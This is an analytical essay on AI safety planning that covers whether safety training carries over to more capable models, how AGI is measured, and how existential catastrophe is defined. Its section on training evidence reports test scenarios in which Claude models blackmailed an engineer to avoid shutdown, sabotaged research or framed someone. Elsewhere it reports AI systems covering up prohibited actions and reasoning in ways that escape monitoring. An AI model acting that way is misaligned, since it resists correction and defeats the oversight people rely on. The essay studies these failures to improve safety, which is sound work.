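Another possibility is to plan around society instead of a particular kind of AI. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) charts opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential to transform the world and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between what AI can do and what changes as a result. One corner contains people who expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues place many AI company leaders there, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, who focus on slowing capability growth. The opposite corner contains people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want the technology to fit them.

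Kapoor and colleagues announce a research organisation that takes seriously both highly capable AI and the obstacles to using it, a combination that has been neglected. Medicine is their main example. An enthusiast says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic replies that clinical trials take years however quickly AI discovers drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic about the obstacle, but also want to ask how to make drug testing faster. They treat risk in a similar way. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they see aligning models as only one of several defences, and they call resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected.

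Narayanan and Kapoor's position has moved closer to the mainstream of AI safety. Their earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), offered an alternative to seeing AI as a potential superintelligence and compared AI to electricity and the internet. In the newer essay, they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research.

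Resilience could be useful whichever AI arrives, since better defences against pandemics would help whether a terrorist or a superintelligence released the virus. How much they would help depends on whether human institutions would still control the pace of change once superintelligence existed. Kapoor and colleagues think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects. Soares worries about a system that would not need anyone's cooperation, against which ordinary defences might fail. If Soares is right, resilience would help least in the most harmful cases.

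### Do the two efforts compete?

The choice matters less if work on current AI and work on superintelligence draw on different resources. In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, Krakovna (2018) considers whether they compete for media attention, money and people. Krakovna saw some conflict over media attention, but most coverage of advanced AI was so alarmist that Krakovna would have been glad for journalists to drop superintelligence altogether. Krakovna saw little competition for money, because donors such as Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk were unlikely to fund safety work that had no bearing on advanced AI. There was also little competition for people, since someone who cares mainly about social justice would probably not have worked on superintelligence anyway. Baum makes a related point that, among futurists, advanced AI competes for attention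 more with nuclear war and global warming than with today's AI.

Krakovna's account was plausible for a small field with separate donors, though it rested on observation and gave no figures for budgets. It is less convincing for a team inside an AI company, which has to divide the same staff between this year's model and the models that may follow. Two such teams, both working on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), have recently changed how they do this. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's team used to concentrate on a long-term programme to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the past year it has moved towards work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Lewis Smith and seven colleagues, describes a similar change at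 Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring the results. These researchers do face a trade-off, because working on current problems leaves them less time for the older programme.

### An illustrative calculation

A small calculation can show what such a team's decision depends on. All the numbers here are invented. Let N be the near-term benefit of making current systems safer, and let F be the benefit if someone addresses the superintelligence problem. A share r of the work on current systems carries over to superintelligence. Direct work on superintelligence succeeds only if its assumptions about that system are correct, which has a probability of s. The two options then yield:

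- Work on current systems: N + rF
- Direct work on superintelligence: sF

The two options yield the same when s = r + N/F. With N = 1, F = 20 and r = 0.1, this happens at s = 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, where each option yields 3. If the team thinks its assumptions about superintelligence have more than a 15 per cent chance of being right, it should work on superintelligence directly.

| N | F | r | Break-even s |
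|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 200 | 0.1 | 0.105 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.3 | 0.35 |

Multiplying the stakes by ten lowers the break-even point only from 0.15 to 0.105, and no increase in F can push it below r. Enormous stakes make the near-term benefit irrelevant, but they equally multiply the value of whatever carries over from current systems. The enormous importance of superintelligence therefore does not by itself justify working on it directly. The team still has to judge whether its guesses about superintelligence are more likely to be right than its present methods are to carry over.

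The calculation treats the decision as all or nothing, although the first few researchers on a neglected problem usually achieve more than the hundredth, which is a reason to divide the effort. It also assumes that a tenth of a solution brings a tenth of the benefit, but if Soares is right, it may bring none. Finally, it assumes that superintelligence will arrive. A planner who gives that a 25 per cent chance should multiply F by 0.25, which reduces it from 20 to 5 and doubles the break-even point to 0.30.

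The values of r and s are also linked, since both would be higher if superintelligence came from current methods. The value of s can also change over time. A team whose assumptions have a 15 per cent chance of being right could, by Christiano's bound, become up to 6.7 times as productive by waiting until it knew more, provided there was still time to act. Neither option can do harm in the calculation, but Karnofsky warns that many actions that would help under one theory of how AI will develop would be harmful under another.

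### Evidence on whether safety training carries over

Nobody can measure r for a superintelligence, but researchers can measure how well safety training carries over to unfamiliar situations and to somewhat larger models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed results, from an investigation of a failure in Anthropic's models.

Nearly all of the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of conversations with a user. This had worked well enough while people mainly used the models for chat, but it did not work when the models acted as agents, using tools such as email to pursue a goal. In fictional test scenarios, some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the training had left a gap, and that in unfamiliar situations the models fell back on patterns from the text they had first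 learned from, which includes a lot of science fiction about badly behaved AI.

To find out what would close the gap, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training. They then measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios that offered it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Anthropic had originally trained Claude Sonnet 4 before publishing the scenarios, so the model could not have learned about them from the internet.

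The obvious remedy, training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22 per cent to 15 per cent. When the researchers changed the process so that the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Expanding that dataset to about 85 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) lowered it to about 1 per cent.

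A very different dataset did as well with only 3 million tokens. In its examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, so the AI has no tools and is not itself tempted to misbehave. The quality of the advice was crucial. Without a final step in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

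Models trained on close imitations of the test scored well on its three scenarios but did not improve on a separate, broader audit, whereas the model trained to give advice did. Kutasov and colleagues found the same pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had trained it on imitations of the test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training. A planner who measured safety by the blackmail rate would have considered the two models about equally safe.

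In further experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI characters behaving well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 per cent to 19 per cent in one comparison, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that similar documents can change what a model learns from its later training. Two models given identical examples of good behaviour could end up with different values if they had first been trained on different documents. In the calculation, r therefore depends on the training method, and researchers can raise it.

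These results are encouraging but limited. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with one company's small and mid-sized models, and they acknowledge having no systematic evidence of how the methods scale. They also say that current models are not capable enough for a tendency to blackmail to be catastrophic, so none of the tests involved what Carlsmith would call a dangerous input.

Seven months later, Lindsey, from the same company, was more pessimistic, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier account, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that much of the obvious training generalized poorly. But Lindsey was writing after Anthropic had applied the better methods to several generations of models, which suggests that those methods have not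 solved the problem.

The best evidence about larger models comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers that each tried to correct one of ten failures, such as deception or flattering the user. Each automated researcher searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and adjusted the method to improve the model's scores. The best methods also worked on a test the automated researchers had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

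That is direct evidence of carry-over to bigger systems, though a model that one chip can train in half an hour is presumably much smaller than the leading ones. A 4.7-fold increase in size is also weak evidence about what happens when models go from being unable to escape human control to being able to. There is reasonable evidence that some methods carry over to new situations and that others only appear to. We can only extrapolate about carry-over to superintelligence, so a planner could defend almost any value of r.

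### How 2026 capabilities have narrowed the gap

In 2016, existing AI and superintelligence looked like very different targets for safety research. Researchers could run experiments on cleaning robots and game-playing programs, while an AI that deceived its overseers was a subject for philosophers. By late 2026, developers were investigating actual cases of such behaviour. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions their instructions prohibited. Work on these failures has an immediate benefit, and it also concerns the kind of behaviour people fear from a superintelligence.

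Current AI has also begun to do safety research. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing methods for the same safety tests that automated researchers worked on, and the best automated methods beat theirs. Giving the automated researchers human ideas to start from did not improve their results. Work on current systems could therefore influence later ones in a way the calculation ignores. If today's models help design the safety training of their successors, a flaw in today's models could spoil that work, so making them trustworthy is valuable beyond any techniques that carry over.

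The same result may be a reason to put more human effort into preparing for superintelligence. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that public tests can measure. They contrast these with tasks such as finding out what a model knows but does not say, where human judges may be unable to tell whether an answer is right and could miss an automated researcher's mistakes. If AI can do much of the measurable work cheaply, human researchers are more useful on problems that have no good measure, including many that matter most for superintelligence.

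Researchers still disagree about how close current systems are to automating AI research as a whole. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. They plan to repeat the tests regularly with newer models. Their finding is consistent with that of Chen and colleagues, because when an automated researcher has a benchmark to improve, its success is easy to verify.

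Greater capability has made current systems harder to learn from in one respect. Developers have relied heavily on reading the reasoning that models write before they answer. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This method of oversight may therefore be losing its value from one generation of models to the next, well before superintelligence. This is part of Lindsey's case for methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

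Of the four things Prunkl and Whittlestone separate, certainty and extremity still distinguish the two targets, but capability and timing now do so much less than before. Researchers can study deception in current models, but they still can't observe what an AI would do if it could take over. For many planners, the most useful target is now between the two: models a generation or two ahead of current ones, built by similar methods and able to do much of the work of AI research. Researchers can start testing safety methods for those systems on existing models and check within a year or so whether the methods still work on the newer ones. Planners need to specify what the systems can do, because "the next generation" will refer to different models within months.

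## Setting the level of ability that counts

A plan for AI that can do much of AI research still needs a way to tell when such AI exists. Forecasters and researchers have tried expert surveys, checklists, scores modelled on intelligence tests, and the length of tasks AI can finish. Their answers differ by decades, and much of the difference comes from the choice of measure.

### Existence, deployment and effect

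The RAND review describes three stages: a capability exists, people deploy it widely, and it measurably changes society. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 are forecasting different stages, so both can be right if AI takes about 15 years to spread.

That condition is itself a forecast, and the precedents support both slow and fast adoption. Sarma and colleagues note that American manufacturing as a whole did not become more productive until two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and sufficiently capable AI might also speed up its own deployment. If the gap between the first and third stages were two years, the researcher and the economist would contradict each other after all.

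The first stage matters most for safety, but it may be the hardest for outsiders to observe. A company can keep a new system private, and laboratory tests are better at showing that a system can do a narrow task than that it has a broad ability. Training compute is easier to count, but the same amount can produce systems of different ability. Most of the measures below try to identify this first stage, and none of them gives a date for mass unemployment or any other effect on society.

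### Two wordings, 69 years apart

The largest survey of AI researchers shows how much the wording of a threshold matters. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in one of six leading AI venues during the previous year (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked in two different ways when AI would overtake people.

"High-level machine intelligence" arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Full automation of labor" arrives when unaided machines could carry out every occupation "better and more cheaply than human workers". Both questions included instructions to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption". The second instruction places both questions at the first of RAND's stages.

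The question about high-level machine intelligence had 1,714 respondents, and the one about full automation of labour had 774. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves for each question. The average curve reaches 50 per cent in 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and in 2116 for full automation of labour.

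The aggregate forecast puts full automation of occupations 69 years after machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Logically, it should come no later, because occupations are made up of tasks. It might even come first, because some tasks belong to no occupation.

Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents expected full automation later when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents were asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made full automation seem further off. Some may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks". Others may have answered about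 adoption despite being told not to.

Most of these explanations concern how people read a questionnaire rather than what AI will be able to do. Whether a planner quotes 2047 or 2116 as the experts' date for human-level AI therefore depends partly on how the question was worded. The form of the answer matters as well. Given the same definition of high-level machine intelligence, respondents who had to name the year in which it would have a 50 per cent chance put it 17 years away, while those who had to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved, from 2060 to 2047, in the year that included the launch of ChatGPT.

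The gap has also persisted, with the two dates more than 60 years apart in all three surveys of the series. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey of 352 researchers, gave full automation of labour a 50 per cent chance within 122 years. The height of the threshold seems to affect the forecasts much less. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey from late 2019, asked about machines that could do "every or almost every task", which should be easier to achieve. Its respondents put the 50 per cent point at 2060, compared with 2061 for the 2016 respondents.

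The early forecast dates depend less on the wording. Respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and full automation a 10 per cent chance by 2037, a gap of ten years instead of 69. The early dates are also more useful for judging how soon a government might need to be ready.

Specialists can confuse the definitions too. Sarma and colleagues describe high-level machine intelligence first as machines outperforming people at every task, and elsewhere as systems that can do most professions as well as a typical human, which is a much lower standard. They also write that the survey's full automation of labour requires economic deployment, though respondents were told to disregard adoption. Deployment can take decades, so this second error makes the 69-year gap look reasonable, when the gap is the best evidence that the survey's dates are unreliable.

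The Forecasting Research Institute published the first results of a newer survey, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in November 2025. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median expert on the panel expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. This forecast is about AI's effects on society, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the 2047 date.

### A checklist and its slowest item

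Forecasting platforms avoid some of this confusion by writing resolution criteria. A well-known question on Metaculus, for example, is when developers will announce the first "weakly general" AI. To qualify, a single system has to meet four criteria, each of which a typical college-educated person could meet easily.

The first is a Turing test, in which judges hold written conversations and try to tell the machine from a person. The system must reliably pass a test equivalent to the one for the Loebner Prize's silver medal. That chatbot contest has since closed without awarding the medal, so someone would have to stage a similar test. Companies also train their assistants to admit to being AI, so an entrant would need instructions to pretend to be human.

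The second is a score of at least 90 per cent on a robust set of Winograd schemas. These are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, such as whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 87.5 per cent on one such set. Developers then largely stopped publishing results for that set and moved to harder tests.

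The third is to match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, by reading images of the pages. In 2016 that took a score of 600 out of 800, and GPT-4 scored 700. But the criterion also requires that the system's training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. This limit is meant to rule out memorisation, and it made sense when researchers assembled small datasets by hand. A model trained on a large part of the internet has almost certainly seen more than ten, and its developer would struggle to prove otherwise.

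The last task is to learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 of its rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play. In 2018 an OpenAI program sometimes found all 24, but it needed far more than 100 hours of practice and could do little else. The system also has to be unified, meaning it could, for instance, explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe its progress in the game.

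A system must meet all four criteria, so the question stays open until the last one is met. A model could do a week of professional programming and still not settle the question, because nobody had tested it on a 1984 video game or because nobody could tell how many exams were in its training data. The game was a reasonable proxy for learning and exploration when it was very hard for specialised programs. Once people use AI agents for much harder work, meeting this criterion depends mostly on whether anyone chooses to run the test, and forecasters have to predict that as well as what AI can do.

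Metaculus also has a stricter question that adds a robotics test, assembling a model car. If a system automated AI research but could not assemble the car, the question would not resolve. That may suit someone who wants to know when machines will match people at everything, but waiting for the question to resolve would be dangerous if the worry is AI that improves itself.

Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They suspect that such questions give dates that are too early, because a concrete target is narrower, and so easier to reach, than the idea it stands for. An incidental criterion has the opposite effect and makes the date later. The direction of the error depends on which criteria the question includes, so a planner has to read them before using the date.

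### Ten domains and one total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score from 0 to 100 per cent, which records partial progress that an all-or-nothing checklist would miss. The paper defines AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". To measure this, it uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on test results.

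The framework has ten domains, each worth 10 per cent of the total score and divided into narrower abilities with their own weights. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth 4 per cent, deduction and understanding other people's minds are worth 2 each, and planning and adapting to unstated rules are worth 1 each. An evaluator runs the AI on tasks adapted from human tests and adds up the results. GPT-4 (2023) scores 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scores 57 per cent.

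Each model's scores vary widely between abilities, which the totals don't show. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but like GPT-4 it scores zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain what it learns from new experience. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers cover up this weakness by giving models very long inputs, so that an AI can reread a whole body of code instead of remembering it. They say this workaround creates an illusion of generality. Their view is reasonable if the aim is to compare AI with a human mind. But a planner concerned with harm may care more about what the system can do with the workaround, because an AI that can carry out a cyberattack using a file of notes is as dangerous as one that can do it from memory.

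The framework specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, which avoids some of the problems of the Metaculus list. Evaluators can use the best tests available, and they can rephrase questions to catch a model that has memorised the answers. The drawback is that graders use judgement, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people may give different scores.

Evaluators also have to decide how to combine the domains. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a critique of several definitions of AGI, credits Hendrycks and colleagues' definition with taking its domains from a theory that the definition's proponents cannot revise to suit themselves. It objects that they still choose the weights, how to adapt human tests to machines and how to combine the scores, and that these choices could change the verdict. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an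 engine, constrained by its weakest part, yet they add the domain scores together, so a strong domain makes up for a weak one. If they took a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores, the zero for memory storage would reduce GPT-5's total from 57 per cent to zero.

They acknowledge that the total could mislead, as with a system that scores 90 per cent overall but has no long-term memory, and recommend publishing the whole profile with the total. For risk, though, the greater problem is that systems with the same total can be dangerous in different ways, or to very different degrees. The last two columns of this table describe invented systems.

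| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 2 | 10 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
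| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 60 | 60 |

Systems A and B both score 60 per cent. System A is a household companion that sees and hears well, talks naturally and remembers its owner's habits, but can barely plan or calculate. A criminal might use it to imitate a relative on the telephone. System B works only with text. It gets the framework's highest score for reasoning and calculation and remembers much of what it learns, so it could really help someone design a pathogen or a more powerful AI.

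Suppose a government decides to act when a system scores 70 per cent. Giving System B perfect hearing would raise its score past that threshold, although hearing would add almost nothing to its value to a bioweapons programme. Teaching it advanced virology would make it more dangerous without changing its score, because the framework tests what well-educated people commonly know and leaves out specialist expertise.

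Hendrycks and colleagues would probably agree, since they list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. "Pandemic AI" could engineer and produce pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. "Cyberwarfare AI" could carry out complex campaigns against critical infrastructure, and "Recursive AI" could run the entire AI research process without people. A planner worried about any of these should test for it directly, regardless of the system's AGI score.

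Leading models already show a mild version of the same pattern. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led it by 167 to 164 on software engineering. Someone worried mainly about AI that writes software might reasonably look first at the model with the lower overall score.

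### The length of a task

METR, the organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, uses a more familiar unit, time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon, which measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it. METR pays specialists to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

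The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though it is often misread as how long an AI can work unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. A model's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance at every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. An experienced employee might do the same work much faster.

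| Model | Measured | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown a little over threefold a year. METR published its latest measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the doubling time at 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, citing the news site The Information.

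Forecasters have had trouble keeping up with progress even on this well-defined scale. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be below about 40. In early March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already seemed much too conservative. By November the horizon had reached a working week, or about 40 hours, which was the upper end of Cotra's range.

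### When a benchmark runs out

By then the original tasks were no longer much use for testing the best models. A benchmark is saturated when leading systems pass nearly everything in it, so their scores are too close to rank them. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often become saturated within two years of release.

METR's suite had few tasks long enough that the newest models failed them, and for many of the longest tasks its staff had estimated how long a human would take instead of measuring it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore ran from 5.3 hours to 66, a range of more than three and a half doublings, or about two years of progress at the older rate. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

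The November update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Adding tasks extends the scale but can also change what it measures. When METR (2026) revised the suite in January, it judged the improvement worth a "slight change in the quantity being estimated" and stressed the need to define which tasks the horizon should cover. A planner who wrote "a 40-hour horizon" into a strategy would have to specify which suite the figure refers to and what happens when METR replaces it.

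Equal increases in time horizon do not always mean equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between two and 30 minutes of human time, then get steadily harder. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI ability has equal steps in the way that degrees Celsius do. This is a serious objection to claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down, but it matters less for a threshold, which only requires that a higher reading mean a more able system.

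Errors in the human times seem to matter more. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error as large as the normal variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 40 hours could then be anything from 17 to 92 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, though, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress. The error could therefore determine whether a particular model is judged to have crossed a line, but a government estimating roughly when models will cross it could mostly ignore the error.

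More basically, the horizon comes mainly from software tasks that a computer can mark. For the November update, METR also tried work that depends on judgement, asking models to design new tests of AI ability, which its researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI research requires both long programming tasks and judgement about which experiments are worth running, so a horizon of a working week does not mean that AI can do a week of a researcher's job.

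### Benchmarks and strategic risk

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that participants in its Washington meeting of policymakers and experts thought definitions based on benchmarks, such as the entrance exam for American law schools, were poorly suited to assessing strategic risk. They wanted to define advanced AI by thresholds that matter to national security: automating substantial parts of research and development, operating autonomously for long periods, or shaping military and strategic outcomes.

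Epoch AI's tests on office work support part of this view. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In this case, the benchmarks overstated how useful the models were. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a system with a middling total, like System B, can have a dangerous combination of strengths.

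But the participants' alternative leaves much of the original problem unsolved. One speaker described AGI as the equivalent of millions of programmers limited only by computing power. Another described "deception machines" that would keep governments and armies in a permanent fog of war, and a third described a system able to "automate the process of automation". These systems differ, and the second might well arrive years before the third. Words such as "substantial" and "long" also need numbers before anyone can say that a system has crossed the threshold, and finding those numbers will require tests. METR's time horizon is the kind of benchmark the participants distrusted, but it is one of the few measurements that bear on whether an AI could complete a long project by itself.

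Sarma and colleagues would reconsider any plan that assumes AGI is far off once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks unaided, or once it automates more than half of AI research. At the current doubling time, AI is perhaps a few months from the first threshold on METR's scale, at least for tasks that a computer can mark. The second is closer to what planners fear, but outsiders can't measure it. Newsroom America mentions another METR study, from November, which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. The public version was heavily redacted. Sarma and colleagues expect competing companies to hesitate to share such figures, which would leave governments to infer them from indirect and much less reliable signs.

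## Stating the harm precisely enough to forecast

Forecasters would still have to decide which harm to forecast even if they could measure perfectly what AI can do. Most people who worry about existential catastrophe have in mind both extinction and futures in which humanity survives in a much worse state. Forecasters have found it hard to turn the second kind of outcome into a question that can be resolved.

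### What counts as an existential catastrophe

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) surveys the possible definitions, starting with the simplest, human extinction. Humanity will die out eventually, so only early extinction can be a catastrophe, and even early extinction would not be one if our descendants merely evolved into another species. Greaves arrives at the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. This definition leaves out a permanent worldwide dictatorship and a nuclear war from which civilisation never recovers, either of which might be about as bad.

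A broader definition of existential catastrophe could cover any event that destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Whether an event qualifies would then depend on how things turned out. People living under a new world dictatorship could not be sure that it qualified, because it might collapse in ten years. The definition might also include some innocent events. Helping a stranger across the road changes whom that person meets and, eventually, who is born. If one of those people founded a permanent dictatorship a century later, the help would count as an existential catastrophe.

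Greaves prefers to judge an event by what it does to the expected value of the future, which is the average value of all the ways things could go, weighted by their probabilities. An event is then an existential catastrophe if

E(before) − E(after the event) > α × (E(before) − E(after immediate extinction)),

where E is expected value and α is a large fraction. In words, the event must destroy more than a share α of what immediate extinction would destroy. Greaves suggests that α might be 90 per cent, but thinks 50 per cent would also be reasonable.

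Most writers, including the philosopher Toby Ord, use a third definition, the loss of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves tests this on a dictatorship that people have only a 1 per cent chance of ever overthrowing. Suppose humanity's future was worth 100 before the dictatorship, a future spent entirely under it is worth 5, and extinction is worth 0 (the numbers are invented). If "potential" means the best future that is still possible, the dictatorship has destroyed none of it, because a future worth 100 could still happen. But the expected value has fallen to 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100, or about 6, a loss of 94 per cent, which is enough to count on either value of α. Greaves concludes that "potential", properly understood, amounts to expected value.

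The reason the probabilities change also matters. In another of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship secretly uses AI to make itself permanent, and people still hope to overthrow it. If they later discover the truth, their estimate of the future's value will collapse, so a definition that counts any such drop would treat the discovery as the catastrophe. Greaves favours counting only the changes that an event causes, which makes the discovery evidence of a catastrophe that has already happened.

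This definition is careful, but a forecaster can't use it directly because no statistic measures the expected value of the future, and two judges with different values could disagree about whether it had fallen by half. Greaves describes how to avoid this problem by replacing the value judgement with a factual description of the cases that seem to matter most. The description will usually be narrower than the original idea, and people with other values or expectations may think it omits something important.

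### A tenth of humanity, or nearly everyone

The Forecasting Research Institute used factual descriptions of this kind in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. Eighty were superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics. The other 89 were experts on AI, nuclear war, biology or existential risk.

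The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The median AI expert gave AI a 12 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3 per cent chance of causing extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13 per cent and 0.38 per cent. If an official asks how large AI experts think the risk is, the correct answer could be 12 per cent or 3 per cent, depending on whether the official means catastrophe or extinction.

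The way a question is asked can affect the forecast more than the size of the harm does. When the organisers asked members of the public about existential risk, the median answer was 5 per cent in one version and one in 15 million in another. The versions differed in the example probabilities they showed and in whether people answered in percentages or odds. Experts are probably less suggestible, but the background material for the AI questions included seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5 per cent.

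Nobody can reward a forecaster for being right about extinction, so for the long-term questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting other forecasters' answers, on the theory that people who think hard about the same evidence will converge on the truth. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants did not converge, and that neither the experts nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views in four months of discussion.

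### Eight weeks of trying to agree

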